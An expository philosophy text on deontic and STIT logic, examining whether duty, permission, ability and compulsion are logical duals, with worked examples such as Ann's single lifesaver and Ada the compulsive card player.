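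A formula can display the difference between ideal and available worlds. The logicians Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed defining duty in terms of necessity. In Kanger's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic* follows, the letter d stands for "all normative demands are met":

MUST φ = □(d → φ)

MAY φ = ◇(d ∧ φ)

If □ means "settled", ◇φ and MAY φ differ only in d. Treating duty as the dual of ◇ leaves d out and equates MUST φ with □φ. But MUST d is □(d → d), which is a theorem, so the equation implies □d, meaning it is settled that everyone meets every demand, whatever they do.

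The difference in quantifiers shows up in the laws for "and" and "or". Because MUST works as "all", two duties combine into one:

(MUST φ ∧ MUST ψ) → MUST(φ ∧ ψ)

If we replace each MUST by ¬ABLE¬ and contrapose, we get

ABLE(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ) → (ABLE ¬φ ∨ ABLE ¬ψ).

This is the distribution law that the pack of cards refutes. Anyone who keeps the equation has to either accept that law or stop combining duties. Without the law, Nora would have a duty that Tom learn of the delay and a duty that he not learn of it, but no duty that he both learn and not learn of it.

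### The true duals

The dual of MUST is MAY, but not every English word for duty is the dual of the "can" that grants permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic* gives the example "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", which is sensible advice. If "ought" were the dual of this "can", the sentence would imply both that there is no duty to attend and that there is one. The entry concludes that this "can" is the dual of "must" and that "ought" is weaker. So MUST corresponds to the English "must", even though many logicians read their operator as "ought".

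For ABLE, the dual comes from the definition, ABLE φ = ◇[i]φ, by moving "not" inwards one operator at a time:

¬ABLE ¬φ

= ¬◇[i]¬φ

= □¬[i]¬φ

= □⟨i⟩φ

The last formula is Brown's stronger "might", which is true of whatever the agent has no way to rule out. In Nora's moment, the four operators give these results:

| Operator | q | ¬q | p | ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUST | true | false | false | false |
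| MAY | true | false | true | true |
| ABLE | true | true | false | false |
| □⟨i⟩ | false | false | true | true |

The dual of ABLE, □⟨i⟩, differs in truth value from MUST for q, p and ¬p. It differs from ABLE for all four statements, though this is particular to the example. If a third choice had guaranteed that Tom learns of the delay, ABLE p and □⟨i⟩p would both have been true.

McNamara (2004) reaches a similar result for a weaker notion of ability. One of his operators means that something is consistent with the agent's abilities, and its dual means that it is inevitable for that agent. Neither this dual nor the previous one expresses duty. Rain tomorrow may be inevitable for Nora, but she has no duty to make it rain.

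Van Berkel and Lyon build their proof system around this way of handling negation. It allows "not" only in front of basic statements, so one negates a formula by replacing each operator with its dual. ¬MUST g becomes MAY ¬g, and ¬ABLE g becomes □⟨i⟩¬g, which means that each of Nora's choices leaves it open that she is somewhere other than the station. Neither result contains MUST. If a logic implies that she has a duty to stay away, that duty comes from a further principle connecting MUST and ABLE.

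### Checking a proposed pair of operators

The following checks apply to any pair of operators for duty and ability, including pairs that do not use STIT.

1. **Decide which kind of ability the operator expresses.** An operator for general ability never registers Nora as unable to get to the station, so her case tests nothing.
2. **Write out the clauses.** For each operator, state which worlds it draws on and whether it requires "all", "some" or a combination.
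3. **Calculate the duals.** Move "not" inwards through each clause and compare the result with the other operator. Any difference means that the two are not duals, even if their names suggest it.
4. **Check "and" and "or".** If the duty operator combines over "and" but the ability operator does not distribute over "or", they cannot be duals.
5. **Look for a deliberate wrong.** Some model should contain a world where MUST φ and [i]¬φ are both true, as MUST q and [i]¬q are at w3, where Nora leaves the phone alone. If there is none, the logic cannot describe someone who breaks a duty on purpose.
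6. **Look for an outcome that depends on luck.** There should be a φ such that the agent can guarantee neither φ nor ¬φ and has no duty either way.
7. **Describe the locked room.** The logic should allow ¬ABLE g without MUST ¬g.

Working backwards from the formula makes a countermodel easier to find. To refute ¬ABLE ¬p → MUST p, for example, we need an ideal world where p is false and, in every choice, a world where p is true. A moment with a single choice containing two ideal worlds that differ over p is enough. Van Berkel and Lyon do this systematically. They try to prove a formula by applying the rules of their system in reverse, and if the attempt cannot succeed, they build a countermodel from the unfinished proof. This search may run forever. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) adds loop detection, so that an algorithm can settle whether a formula of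 these logics is valid.

The locked room needs a check of its own because of where the ideal worlds lie. In w5, outside Nora's moment, the door is open and she is at the station at noon. Since g is false at w1 to w4, ABLE g is false in every version of the model, but the duties vary:

| Ideal worlds | MUST g | ABLE g | MUST ¬g |
|---|---|---|---|
| w5 | true | false | false |
| w1 and w5 | false | false | false |
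| w1 and w2 | false | false | true |

If w5 is the only ideal world, Nora still has the duty she cannot meet, and she has no duty to stay away. Philosophers who think that her duty lapses can make both w1 and w5 ideal, which leaves her with neither duty. The model in the last row, which refuted the equation, fails this check because under D3 whatever is settled is a duty, including Nora's absence from the station. Some theories accept this result. In the logic with D3, everything impossible is forbidden, but some things that an agent is unable to do are not, as p shows.

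## Deciding whether an act the agent cannot do is forbidden

Duty and ability are not duals, but a designer might still want half of the failed equation:

¬ABLE φ → MUST ¬φ

On this principle, whatever an agent cannot do is forbidden. If we contrapose it and write MAY φ for ¬MUST ¬φ, it becomes "may implies can":

MAY φ → ABLE φ

"May implies can" is stronger than "ought implies can". Since duty implies permission by axiom D, "may implies can" yields MUST φ → ABLE φ, but "ought implies can" leaves open whether someone may do what she cannot do.

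In the Gifford Archives' *Norms and Existence*, a chapter of the book *Norm and Action*, von Wright made "may implies can" depend on what permission is. If permission is only the absence of a prohibition, he wrote, an agent is permitted to do anything she cannot do, because prohibitions presuppose ability. If permission is a kind of norm in its own right, "ought implies can" does not settle the question, and he chose to let permission presuppose ability as well. On his view, nobody can command, permit or prohibit an act that the agent is generally unable to do, so such an act is neither obligatory, permitted nor forbidden. Inferring "forbidden" from "not permitted" requires MAY and MUST to be duals, as they are here by definition.

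### How impossible acts become forbidden

The principle can enter a logic without anyone choosing it. Under D3, the condition that ideal worlds lie inside the moment, an act that happens in no world of the moment happens in no ideal world:

□¬φ → MUST ¬φ

Impossible acts, such as Nora's being at the station, are then vacuously forbidden. They count as forbidden only because no ideal world could contain them, even if there is no reason against doing them.

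Ethical theories can have the same result without mentioning possible worlds. Many assess only the agent's options and count an act as an option only if the agent is able to do it. Blumberg (2024) points out in a draft paper, *Inability and Permission*, that on some of these theories people ought to do whatever follows from their best options. You will not cure cancer whichever option you take, so these theories imply that you ought not to cure cancer.

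An act is not forbidden merely because the agent is unable to do it, as the example of Tom and the news of the delay shows. An agent is unable to bring about φ if every available choice contains at least one world where φ is false, whereas φ is forbidden only if it is false in every ideal world.

Inability implies prohibition in general only if each ideal world is a whole choice by itself. The second step of the argument about the full equation proves this, because it uses only this half of the equation. An agent who does what she ought to do would then never leave anything to luck or to other people. D3 alone gives the weaker principle MAY φ → ◇φ, "may implies possible". The two principles coincide if ABLE means ◇, so anyone who combines D3 with the possibility analysis of ability has accepted "may implies can".

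### Dropping D3 or requiring that duties be violable

Without D3, the ideal worlds can include some that are no longer open. Suppose again that w1 and w5 are both ideal for Nora. She is then permitted to be at the station, although she cannot be there. She does not set fire to the station in either world, so she has a duty not to, although she cannot set fire to it from behind a locked door. A logic without D3 can therefore permit some impossible acts and forbid others. Contradictory acts remain forbidden because they happen in no world.

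The other repair keeps D3 but counts only duties that could be violated, written MUST φ ∧ ◇¬φ. Van Berkel and Lyon call these weak deliberative obligations. An act φ is then forbidden if MUST ¬φ ∧ ◇φ is true. Nora's presence at the station is impossible, so it is no longer forbidden.

Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, gives an argument that would justify this repair. He calls a statement historically necessary if everything that has happened so far entails it, which is close to "settled". Let H be the whole history of the world up to now. His argument that only possible things are forbidden has three steps:

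1. If φ is forbidden, then φ is forbidden given H.
2. If φ is forbidden given H, then "φ and H" is forbidden given H, because we are now considering only worlds where H is true.
3. If "φ and H" is forbidden given H, then "φ and H" is not a contradiction.

It follows that whatever is forbidden is compatible with what has already happened. Vranas supports the parallel first step for duties with an example. At five o'clock a commander orders a soldier to stand watch after midnight, and at six he announces that nobody need stand watch if the alert ends before midnight. The alert ends at eight. From then on, the soldier has no duty to stand watch given that the alert ended early, and since that is now in the past, she has no duty to stand watch at all.

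The third step is the contentious one, because in the standard system every theorem is a duty and so every contradiction is forbidden. Vranas gives two examples of what goes wrong if everything settled is a duty. Someone who promised to phone by two o'clock, and did, would forever have a duty to have phoned by two. Once a murderer has killed his victim, he would have a duty to kill the victim at some time.

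Both examples count against D3, which turns settled facts into duties, but not against the rule about theorems. A designer who drops D3 avoids both and is left only with duties such as either being at the station or not being there. Vranas thinks that accepting only some settled statements as duties would complicate deontic logic. In a logic based on ideal worlds, it is the simpler option, because the plain clause for MUST already gives this result and requiring duties to be violable adds a condition.

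Requiring duties to be violable also exempts too much. If nobody can have a duty to avoid the impossible, then Nora, behind her locked door, has no duty not to set fire to the station. Under the stronger version that van Berkel and Lyon define, MUST φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ, an act is forbidden only if MUST ¬φ ∧ ABLE φ is true, so nothing an agent is unable to do is forbidden. If an act is permitted whenever there is no such duty against it, then everything beyond the agent's ability is permitted, which is the opposite extreme from "may implies can". Vranas holds that impossible acts are not forbidden but does not infer that they are permissible, all things considered.

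### One lifesaver and two people drowning

Blumberg argues that both extremes are wrong. His main case against "may implies can" is set on a cruise ship in a storm. Bill and Charlie have been washed out to sea, and Ann is the only person who can help. Everybody knows that she has a single lifesaver, so she can save either of them but not both. Blumberg compares three sentences:

- Ann is permitted to save both Bill and Charlie.
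- Ann is not permitted to save both Bill and Charlie.
- It is morally wrong for Ann to save both Bill and Charlie.

He and the people he consulted found the first acceptable and the other two unacceptable. If "may" implies "can", the first should be false and the other two true. Similarly, it sounds right to say that you are permitted to cure cancer, and wrong to say that you are not.

The principle also implies that people have a duty to do whatever they cannot help doing, since substituting ¬φ for φ gives ¬ABLE ¬φ → MUST φ. A compulsive gambler would therefore have a duty to gamble, and a serial killer who cannot stop would have a duty to go on killing. D3 gives the same result for the gambler if the gambling is settled, because the gambler then gambles in every ideal world.

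Blumberg gives no figures for how many people share these judgements about sentences. But the cases are extreme enough that they do not depend on fine points about ability. Ann does not save both men in any world of her moment, so every theory of ability that keeps the number of lifesavers fixed implies that she cannot save both.

Defenders of the principle could reply that a permission presupposes ability, so that "Ann may save both" is neither true nor false. Blumberg objects that sentences whose presuppositions fail usually sound wrong, as "The King of France is happy" does, whereas the sentence about Ann sounds fine. Blumberg also objects that presuppositions survive negation and questions. "The King of France isn't happy" still conveys that there is a king, but "Ann isn't permitted to take an additional class" does not convey that she is able to take one, since the class might clash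 with her job.

### From "may implies can" to "able to or able not to"

Blumberg's formal argument derives a principle that he calls ability excluded middle:

ABLE φ ∨ ABLE ¬φ

In words, for any given thing, everyone is able to do it or able not to do it. The proof considers the case in which the agent has a duty that φ and the case in which she does not. It uses "ought implies can", which follows from "may implies can".

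| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MUST φ ∨ ¬MUST φ | tautology |
| 2 | MUST φ | first case |
| 3 | ABLE φ | line 2, "ought implies can" |
| 4 | ABLE φ ∨ ABLE ¬φ | line 3 |
| 5 | ¬MUST φ | second case |
| 6 | MAY ¬φ | line 5, duality of MUST and MAY |
| 7 | ABLE ¬φ | line 6, "may implies can" |
| 8 | ABLE φ ∨ ABLE ¬φ | line 7 |
| 9 | ABLE φ ∨ ABLE ¬φ | lines 1, 2–4 and 5–8 |

The conclusion contains no deontic operator. Anyone who accepts "may implies can" thus takes on a commitment about ability alone.

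Blumberg adapts Kenny's examples to show that the conclusion is false. Ann pushes a button that launches a rocket, which she knows will land in a square field. She then receives a joystick that affects the rocket's path, but she does not know where the rocket is heading or what any movement of the joystick does, and she cannot find out. She seems able to hit neither the northern half of the field nor the southern half. But the rocket is certain to land in one half or the other, so not hitting the northern half amounts to hitting the southern half. Ability excluded middle therefore implies that she is able to hit one of the halves.

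How much this proves depends on what ABLE means. On the possibility analysis, excluded middle holds trivially, since at any moment φ is true somewhere or false somewhere. On the guarantee analysis, the rocket may not be a counterexample. If each position of the joystick would send the rocket to a definite half, then each position is a choice that guarantees a half, and Ann lacks only the knowledge of which is which, as Kenny does with the spelling of "seize". The news of the delay is a clean counterexample for the guarantee analysis, because Nora can neither ensure that Tom gets it nor keep it from him.

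The rocket therefore counts against excluded middle only if ability requires knowing how, or some similar kind of control. Blumberg answers Mandelkern's objection that, if Ann plainly lacks the ability, it is odd that we can say she might be able to hit the northern half, or put the chance at 0.5. Mandelkern concludes that success is enough for ability and that we don't know yet whether she will succeed.

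Blumberg accepts that "able" may have such a sense but denies that this sense matters for duty. Suppose Bill is trapped in the northern half with a deadly disease and the rocket is carrying the cure. Ann has no duty to hit the northern half. It is false even that she might have one, and the chance that she has one is zero. If luck were enough for the relevant kind of ability, there should be an even chance that she has this duty.

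A second argument does without the duality of MUST and MAY. Someone who has a duty to do one thing or another is surely permitted to do at least one of them:

MUST(φ ∨ ψ) → (MAY φ ∨ MAY ψ)

Together with "may implies can", this gives MUST(φ ∨ ψ) → (ABLE φ ∨ ABLE ψ). Suppose that ten people will die unless Ann launches the rocket and hits the field. She ought to hit the field, which means hitting its northern or southern half, but she is not able to hit either half in particular.

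### Permitting whatever the agent cannot do

The opposite answer is that inability always brings permission:

¬ABLE φ → MAY φ

By duality this is equivalent to MUST φ → ABLE ¬φ, so people have a duty to do something only if they are able not to do it. In the debate about free will, Ishtiyaque Haji argues that determinism threatens duty itself, and his argument requires this principle as well as "ought implies can". Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, finds little reason to accept the principle.

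The obvious objection to the claim that an act is forbidden only if the agent can do it is that you have a duty not to commit genocide even if you lack the means or the character to do it. Blumberg also reports a subtler argument from Elzein. Elzein can be certain that she is forbidden to leave the house with a kitchen knife and stab the first person she sees, yet be unsure whether she is able to, since that person may be too strong or too fast. If the prohibition entailed the ability, she could not rationally be more confident of the prohibition than of the ability.

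Blumberg adds a case with two buttons. Button A saves ten people, and button B saves or kills them with equal probability. You ought to save the ten. But you cannot ensure that they are not saved, since even button B may save them, and this principle therefore implies that you have no duty to save them. The case can be modelled as a moment with two choices. Pressing A leads only to a world in which the ten are saved, and pressing B leads to one world in which they are saved and one in which they die. If the world that results from A is the only ideal one, conditions D1 to D5 all hold, but the principle fails.

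His main objection is a clash with a law about "ought" known as weakening:

(MUST φ ∧ MUST ψ) → MUST(φ ∨ ψ)

Weakening infers a duty to do φ or ψ only when both acts are duties, so it is weaker than the inference in Ross's puzzle about the letter. Even philosophers who give up normal modal logic for "ought" try to preserve weakening. Suppose that someone cannot avoid doing φ or ψ, that is, ¬ABLE ¬(φ ∨ ψ). If she is permitted to do whatever she cannot do, she is permitted to do neither, so she has no duty to do φ or ψ. By weakening, at least one of φ and ψ is then not her duty.

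In Blumberg's counterexample, a town has two charitable clubs, one that feeds people in need and one that cares for rescued animals. When Charlie turns thirteen, she can join either club or both. If she makes no choice, the town puts her in one at random, so she cannot avoid joining at least one. But joining both would be best, and it seems that she ought to join the first and that she ought to join the second, since we would advise her to join both.

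The same case shows a problem with requiring that duties be violable. Charlie can stay out of either club but not both. Joining the first and joining the second are therefore both violable duties, but joining at least one is settled, so it is not a violable duty and weakening fails. A defender of violability can reply that there is no point in requiring what will happen anyway, and restrict weakening to conclusions that are not yet settled. Vranas restricts a related principle this way, holding that whatever follows from a duty is also a duty unless it is already historically necessary. The restriction seems reasonable, so the club case alone does not refute the view that settled things are never duties. It does show that a designer cannot combine that view with unrestricted weakening. The prohibitions on genocide and random stabbings are stronger evidence against permitting whatever the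 agent cannot do.

### What would happen if you did it

If some acts we cannot do are permitted and others are forbidden, something must distinguish the two. Peter Graham proposes that duties to do things depend on ability, while duties to refrain do not. Blumberg objects that this explains only half of the contrast. It allows for your duty to refrain from genocide whether or not you could commit it, but it does not rule out a duty to refrain from curing cancer.

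Blumberg's own account compares the agent's real prospects with what would happen if she did the act. It starts from Kratzer's semantics, in which a modal word ranges over the best worlds in a background set. By default this set contains only worlds that fit the facts, including facts about what the agent can do. Permission has the extra condition that "S may do φ" is true or false only if the set includes the worlds where S does φ that are most like the actual one. When this condition is met, the sentence is true if S does φ in at least one of the best worlds in the set.

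The condition is a presupposition, and listeners accommodate it without fuss, just as they accept that a speaker has a sister on hearing "My sister is a lawyer". For Ann the procedure is as follows:

1. At the start, the background set contains only worlds in which she saves Bill, saves Charlie or saves nobody.
2. "Ann may save both" adds the nearest worlds in which she saves both, perhaps because there is a second lifesaver.
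3. Saving both is at least as good as anything she can actually do, so some of the best worlds in the enlarged set are worlds in which she saves both, and the sentence is true.
4. "Ann may blow up the ship" adds the nearest worlds in which she blows it up. These are worse than what she can actually do, so the sentence is false.

Curing cancer and committing genocide differ in the same way. Presuppositions survive negation, so "Ann may not save both" also enlarges the set, and it is false, as it should be. In the nearest worlds where Nora is at the station, the caretaker presumably leaves the door unlocked. Those worlds are no worse than her actual prospects, so she is permitted to be there.

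The account also fits several other judgements. If a second lifesaver would set off a global catastrophe, it no longer sounds right that Ann may save both, so only the nearest worlds in which she saves both matter. A novice at darts is permitted to hit the bullseye when much good depends on it, and the relevant worlds are those in which she is lucky, not those in which she has become an expert. Permission therefore does not mean that the agent would be able to do the act in other circumstances. Mentioning a better but impossible act also does not excuse someone from a duty. For example, nobody can get out of visiting their grandmother by pointing out that curing cancer would be better.

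Blumberg first suggests, for concreteness, ranking worlds by the number of lives saved. Then only worlds in which Ann saves both people would be best in the enlarged set, so she would not be permitted to save just one. He therefore says that saving both must not count as strictly better in the relevant sense, although it is plainly a better outcome. He compares this with donating some or all of your money, where both are permissible though one is better. The ranking thus already depends on how much morality demands, which the semantics does not explain.

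Duty claims cause a more serious difficulty. Blumberg does not extend his condition to them, because it sounds fine to say that Ann need not save exactly two people but must save exactly one. If the first half of that sentence added worlds with two rescues, the second half would be false. So duty ranges over the default set of worlds, in which nobody does what they are unable to do. But then "You ought not to cure cancer" is true by default, since you do not cure it in any world of the set. Similarly, if the set contains only worlds in which the compulsive gambler gambles, then she ought to gamble, which is the result Blumberg used against "may implies can". He can reply that facts about ability restrict the set only by default and that these sentences call for a different set, but his account has no rule for when a sentence does so.

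A natural remedy is to define MUST φ as ¬MAY ¬φ and apply the condition on MAY to it as well. A duty that φ would then require the set to include the nearest worlds in which φ is false. "You ought not to cure cancer" would come out false because the set would have to include worlds in which you cure it, and "the gambler ought to gamble" would come out false too. Ann's duty to save exactly one person would still hold, since the nearest worlds in which she does not do so are presumably those in which she saves nobody, which are already in the set.

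One of Blumberg's examples against a related proposal is also a problem for this remedy. The Dalai Lama gets angry only with good reason, so "If the Dalai Lama is angry, he ought to be angry" sounds true. The remedy would make it false by adding the nearest worlds in which he stays calm, which may well be better. It also still permits the compulsive killer to kill, because he kills in every world in the default set.

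In a logic with one fixed set of ideal worlds, dropping D3 is a simpler way to capture most of these judgements. Ann can then save exactly one person in some of her ideal worlds and both in others, which lie outside her moment. So she may save both, she may save one, she must save at least one, and she must not blow up the ship. The only judgement lost is that she must save exactly one, which is false because she saves two in some ideal worlds. If that duty matters, the logic needs a second duty operator with D3, as it did for Nora's two duties, and under that operator everything impossible is again forbidden.

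## Deciding whether ability has a dual of its own

"Jill cannot but watch another episode" describes a compulsion, not a duty. Jill may even have promised to be asleep by now. Simonelli gives a similar example: "If I eat one Pringle, I just have to eat another one." The speaker could stop after one and has no obligation to go on, but cannot resist. Compulsion and duty are easy to confuse because "must" and "have to" can express either, as in "I have to sneeze" and "I have to pay the fine".

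Here, COMPELLED φ means that the agent cannot avoid bringing about φ. Neither compulsion nor duty implies the other. If w1 and w2 are ideal, Nora has a duty to dial Tom's number but is not compelled to, since she can leave the phone alone. Jill is compelled to watch the episode, but she has no duty to if she does something better in an ideal world outside her moment.

The formal dual of ABLE is □⟨i⟩φ. Whether it is also what "cannot but" means is a further question. The claim that it is amounts to this:

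COMPELLED φ ↔ ¬ABLE ¬φ

### The case for duality

Mandelkern and colleagues defend this equivalence. "Cannot but" and "cannot not" negate both "can" and what follows it, so they seem to express the dual word for word. Martin Hackl claimed in 1998 that the "can" of ability has no dual. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that English merely lacks a word reserved for it, as it does for many other modal notions.

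They use compulsion to test theories of ability, since a good theory of "can" should also give sensible results for "cannot but". In their view, Brown's guarantee analysis fails this test because it makes "cannot but φ" mean "might φ, whatever she does". Willer agrees that "Mary cannot but hit the board" means that she will hit it whatever she does, not that she might.

The simple conditional analysis, on which someone can do what they would do if they tried, also fails. Suppose someone has miswired the lift in John's building, so that the button for the ground floor takes him to the basement and the button for the basement takes him to the ground floor. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press the basement button and arrive at the ground floor. The analysis therefore implies that he cannot but go to the ground floor and, by the same reasoning, that he cannot but go to the basement.

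Mandelkern and colleagues' own analysis avoids this. Under that analysis, someone cannot but do φ if they would do φ whichever available action they tried. John isn't compelled to go to either floor, because each button takes him to a different one. "Cannot but φ" and "cannot but not φ" are then incompatible, as long as at least one action is available.

### The card player and the coma patient

Loets and Zakkou (2022) argue in *Agentive Duality reconsidered* that duality fails if ability requires control. Suppose Ada is a gambling addict who cannot resist a chance to play cards. Someone challenges her to draw a red card from a shuffled pack, half red and half black. Let r be "Ada draws a red card" and b "Ada draws a black card".

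| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬ABLE r | she does not control the colour |
| 2 | ¬ABLE b | she does not control the colour |
| 3 | ¬ABLE ¬r | she could avoid red only by drawing black, which line 2 excludes, or by not drawing, which her addiction excludes |
| 4 | ¬ABLE ¬b | the same reasoning with the colours exchanged |
| 5 | COMPELLED r | line 3 and duality |
| 6 | COMPELLED b | line 4 and duality |

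Ada is compelled to draw a card, but she is compelled neither to draw red nor to draw black, and certainly not to draw a card that is both. "Ada cannot but draw red" sounds just as wrong as "Ada must draw red", so the problem isn't specific to the word "must".

Line 3 follows from line 2 because Ada draws a card in every world open to her, so she draws black in exactly the worlds where she does not draw red. In STIT terms, she has a single choice that contains a red world and a black one. This argument avoids an assumption in the reason given for line 3, that someone able to draw black or not draw at all is able to do one of the two. Many who think that ability requires control reject such inferences.

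In the other case, Billy is in a coma. His body twitches occasionally, but he does nothing. He is clearly unable to leave the room. "Billy can stay in the room" sounds true, as Loets and Zakkou admit, but staying is no more under his control than leaving, so he should not count as able to stay either. Since not leaving amounts to staying, he is also unable not to leave and unable not to stay. Duality then implies that he is compelled to leave and compelled to stay.

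How strong this case is depends on what control means. Someone who takes control to be the absence of luck could say that Billy does control his staying, since his condition explains it. Loets and Zakkou reply that when a doctor taps your knee, your leg rises without any luck, but you don't control it. The clause ABLE φ = ◇[i]φ also avoids the problem, because it counts whatever is settled as an ability. It makes Billy able to stay, and duality then implies only that he is compelled to stay. But the problem remains for the twitches. If his arm may or may not twitch, he is able to ensure neither, so duality implies that he is both compelled to twitch and compelled not to.

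Billy's case is also awkward for Mandelkern and colleagues, whose account excludes such pairs only if some action is available. If no action is available to him, it is trivially true of every available action that he would leave if he tried it, and equally true that he would stay.

The possibility analysis of ability avoids these problems. It implies that Ada can draw red and can draw black, so she is compelled only to draw a card, and that Billy is compelled to stay because staying is settled. Loets and Zakkou therefore conclude that either ability does not require control or compulsion is not the dual of ability.

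### Five objections

One of the five ways to resist the argument that Loets and Zakkou consider is to separate being able to do something from being able to do it at will. On this view, Ada can draw a red card with luck, though not at will, and Billy can stay in the room, though not intentionally. Loets and Zakkou reply that this concedes their point, because they claimed only that duality fails for a "can" that requires control. Schwarz's two readings of "can" illustrate the reply, since compulsion may be the dual of effective "can" but not of transparent "can".

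Another response holds that it is indeterminate whether Ada can draw red, which would make all six lines of the argument indeterminate instead of true. Loets and Zakkou object that "Ada must draw red" is plainly false. They grant that the response can rule out "Ada must draw red and must draw black". If a sentence is indeterminate when it is true on some ways of making vague words precise and false on others, this conjunction is false on all of them. The response does not help with Billy. He definitely cannot leave, so duality makes him compelled to stay, and he avoids also being compelled to leave only if he is definitely able to stay.

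Kendrick (2025) adds in *Ability Modals and Homogeneity* that the indeterminacy view still makes it a logical truth that a compulsive gambler is either able to draw a red card or able not to draw one. He finds the sentence about the gambler unacceptable.

The third objection concerns how one describes the act. Suppose the cards are spread out on a table, and this one is red and that one is black. Ada can take either card, so she can draw red after all, though not under the description "drawing a red card". The guarantee clause treats Kenny's spelling of "seize" in the same way.

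Loets and Zakkou doubt that whether someone is able to do something is independent of how it is described. Suppose you need a large sum to pay for your father's treatment. If you can put all your money on the winning horse, it seems you should. Misty Mountains will win, and you can bet on it, but staking everything on it would be reckless if you don't know that it will win. They also change the Ada example so that descriptions no longer matter. Ada, now addicted to sports challenges, throws darts at a board of red and green tiles and can barely make the darts stick. She is unable to hit this tile or that tile, however one describes them, and the argument still works.

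Perhaps, instead, sentences about ability and compulsion presuppose an agent. "This rock can breathe" sounds odd, and nobody concludes that rocks must breathe because they are unable not to. If addicts and coma patients are not full agents, the conclusions about them may be defective in the same way. Loets and Zakkou reply that sentences about them should then sound odd too, but "Ada can draw a card" and "Mark cannot leave the room and neither can Billy", where Mark is a paralysed roommate, both sound fine.

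This reply works better for Ada than for Billy. Part of the evidence is that "Billy can stay in the room" sounds true, but the coma case requires this sentence to be untrue when "can" expresses ability. If listeners hear the sentence as a remark about Billy's circumstances, the fact that it sounds true is not evidence about what the "can" of ability presupposes.

### Two readings of "cannot but" in STIT

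The last objection is about the scope of negation. Negating the two STIT readings of "able not to do φ", ◇[i]¬φ and ◇¬[i]φ, gives two readings of "cannot but":

- □⟨i⟩φ: every choice leaves φ open.
- □[i]φ: every choice guarantees φ.

The argument about Ada depends on modelling compulsion as □⟨i⟩φ. If compulsion is □[i]φ, she is not compelled to draw red, since drawing a card does not guarantee a red one. Willer, too, assumes that a STIT analysis of compulsion would put "sees to it that" under a necessity operator.

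Loets and Zakkou accept that this blocks their argument, but they think □[i]φ overlooks genuine compulsions. They describe two people:

- Jack is so talkative that he cannot hold his tongue. Still, he might not see to it that he speaks, for instance because he isn't paying attention.
- Katie is a kleptomaniac who cannot but steal. She might catch herself and walk out of the shop, or fail because the goods are glued to the shelf or a guard intervenes.

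Jack is the weaker counterexample. In the STIT models, what an agent sees to does not depend on attention. If Jack talks in every world of the moment, he sees to it that he talks, and □[i]φ is true. He is a counterexample only if he is silent in at least one of those worlds, or if seeing to something requires attention.

Katie's case is harder. Since □[i]φ is equivalent to □φ, a single world in which a guard stops her makes "Katie cannot but steal" false. The problem is worse with the deliberative operator. The formula □[i]ᵈφ requires φ to be both settled and not settled, so it is never true and nobody counts as compelled to do anything.

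On the other reading, □⟨i⟩φ, Katie is compelled to steal if her only choice is to reach for the goods, since that choice could end in theft. But it could also fail, so she is compelled not to steal as well. If she might catch herself, the result depends on how the modeller draws her choices. If walking out is a choice she could make, she can guarantee that there is no theft, and she is not compelled to steal on either reading. If her self-control is a matter of luck, the world where she catches herself belongs to the same choice as the theft, and she is compelled to steal only on □⟨i⟩φ.

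One repair is to treat Katie's compulsion as a compulsion to try to steal. She tries even when a guard stops her, so "every choice guarantees that she tries" can be true. But this does not cover the occasion when she catches herself and does not try. Loets and Zakkou mention that a STIT theorist could instead stop requiring that people do whatever they are compelled to do. "Katie cannot not steal, but she won't" sounds odd, but so does "Katie must go to church, but she won't", even though duties can go unfulfilled.

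The conditional analysis has the same problem with Katie as with Larry and his candy. It implies that she is not compelled to steal if walking out counts as an available action and she would succeed if she tried it. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, object that this kind of theory takes for granted which basic actions, such as raising an arm, an agent is able to perform.

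### Adding ability to the definition

Duality went wrong with Ada and Billy by making them compelled to do things they were unable to do. Loets and Zakkou therefore suggest a different definition for anyone who thinks that ability requires control:

COMPELLED φ ↔ ABLE φ ∧ ¬ABLE ¬φ

The added condition matters only when the agent is neither able to do φ nor able not to. If agents were always able to do one or the other, ¬ABLE ¬φ would imply ABLE φ, and the definition would be equivalent to duality.

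The new definition gives the right results for Ada. She is unable to draw red and unable to draw black, so she is compelled to do neither. She is able to draw a card and unable not to, so she is compelled to draw one. Loets and Zakkou hold that Billy is unable to stay and unable to leave, and is therefore compelled to do neither. But elsewhere they report that "Billy must stay in the room" sounds true to them, so they have to interpret that "must" as describing his circumstances, not a compulsion.

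Neither STIT version of ability gives both results. Ada draws a card in every world of her moment, and Billy stays in every world of his. Under the clause ABLE φ, both are abilities, so Billy is compelled to stay. Under the deliberative version, which excludes whatever is settled, neither is an ability, so Ada is no longer compelled to draw. To distinguish the cases, a model would have to record that Ada acts and Billy does not, in addition to what is true in each choice.

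Some philosophers understand control as a two-way power, meaning that an agent controls φ only if they have both the power to do φ and the power not to. If ability requires control in this sense, then ABLE φ implies ABLE ¬φ, and the definition can never be satisfied.

The definition also counts a free agent as compelled whenever one choice guarantees φ and another leaves φ to chance. Nora is able to ensure that Tom's phone rings but not that it stays silent, so the definition counts her as compelled to make it ring. But she is free to leave her phone alone, and in w4 Tom's phone never rings.

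Loets and Zakkou list it as an advantage of the new definition that "can't" no longer implies "cannot but not". Willer had pointed out that this implication sounds wrong, because "Bob can't hit the bullseye" does not mean that Bob cannot but not hit it. The new definition does make the implication invalid in general, since someone may be unable to do φ and also unable to avoid it. But Bob is unable to hit the bullseye and able not to hit it, since he can put the dart down, so the definition still counts him as compelled not to hit it.

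Willer's own explanation is that failing differs from refraining, which requires an intention. Bob fails to hit the bullseye if he throws and misses, whereas someone who cannot but not hit it would be refraining from hitting it whatever they did. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to compulsions to do something. If Ada draws a black card by chance, she has not refrained from drawing a red one, so being unable to refrain from drawing red does not by itself mean she is compelled to draw it.

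The table compares the three formulas, with ABLE φ as ◇[i]φ. Its entries hold if Katie's only choice is to reach for the goods, a guard may stop her, and a throw by Bob might hit the bullseye by luck.

| φ | □⟨i⟩φ | ABLE φ ∧ ¬ABLE ¬φ | □[i]φ | Is the agent compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada draws a card | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ada draws a red card | yes | no | no | no |
| Billy stays in the room | yes | yes | yes | disputed |
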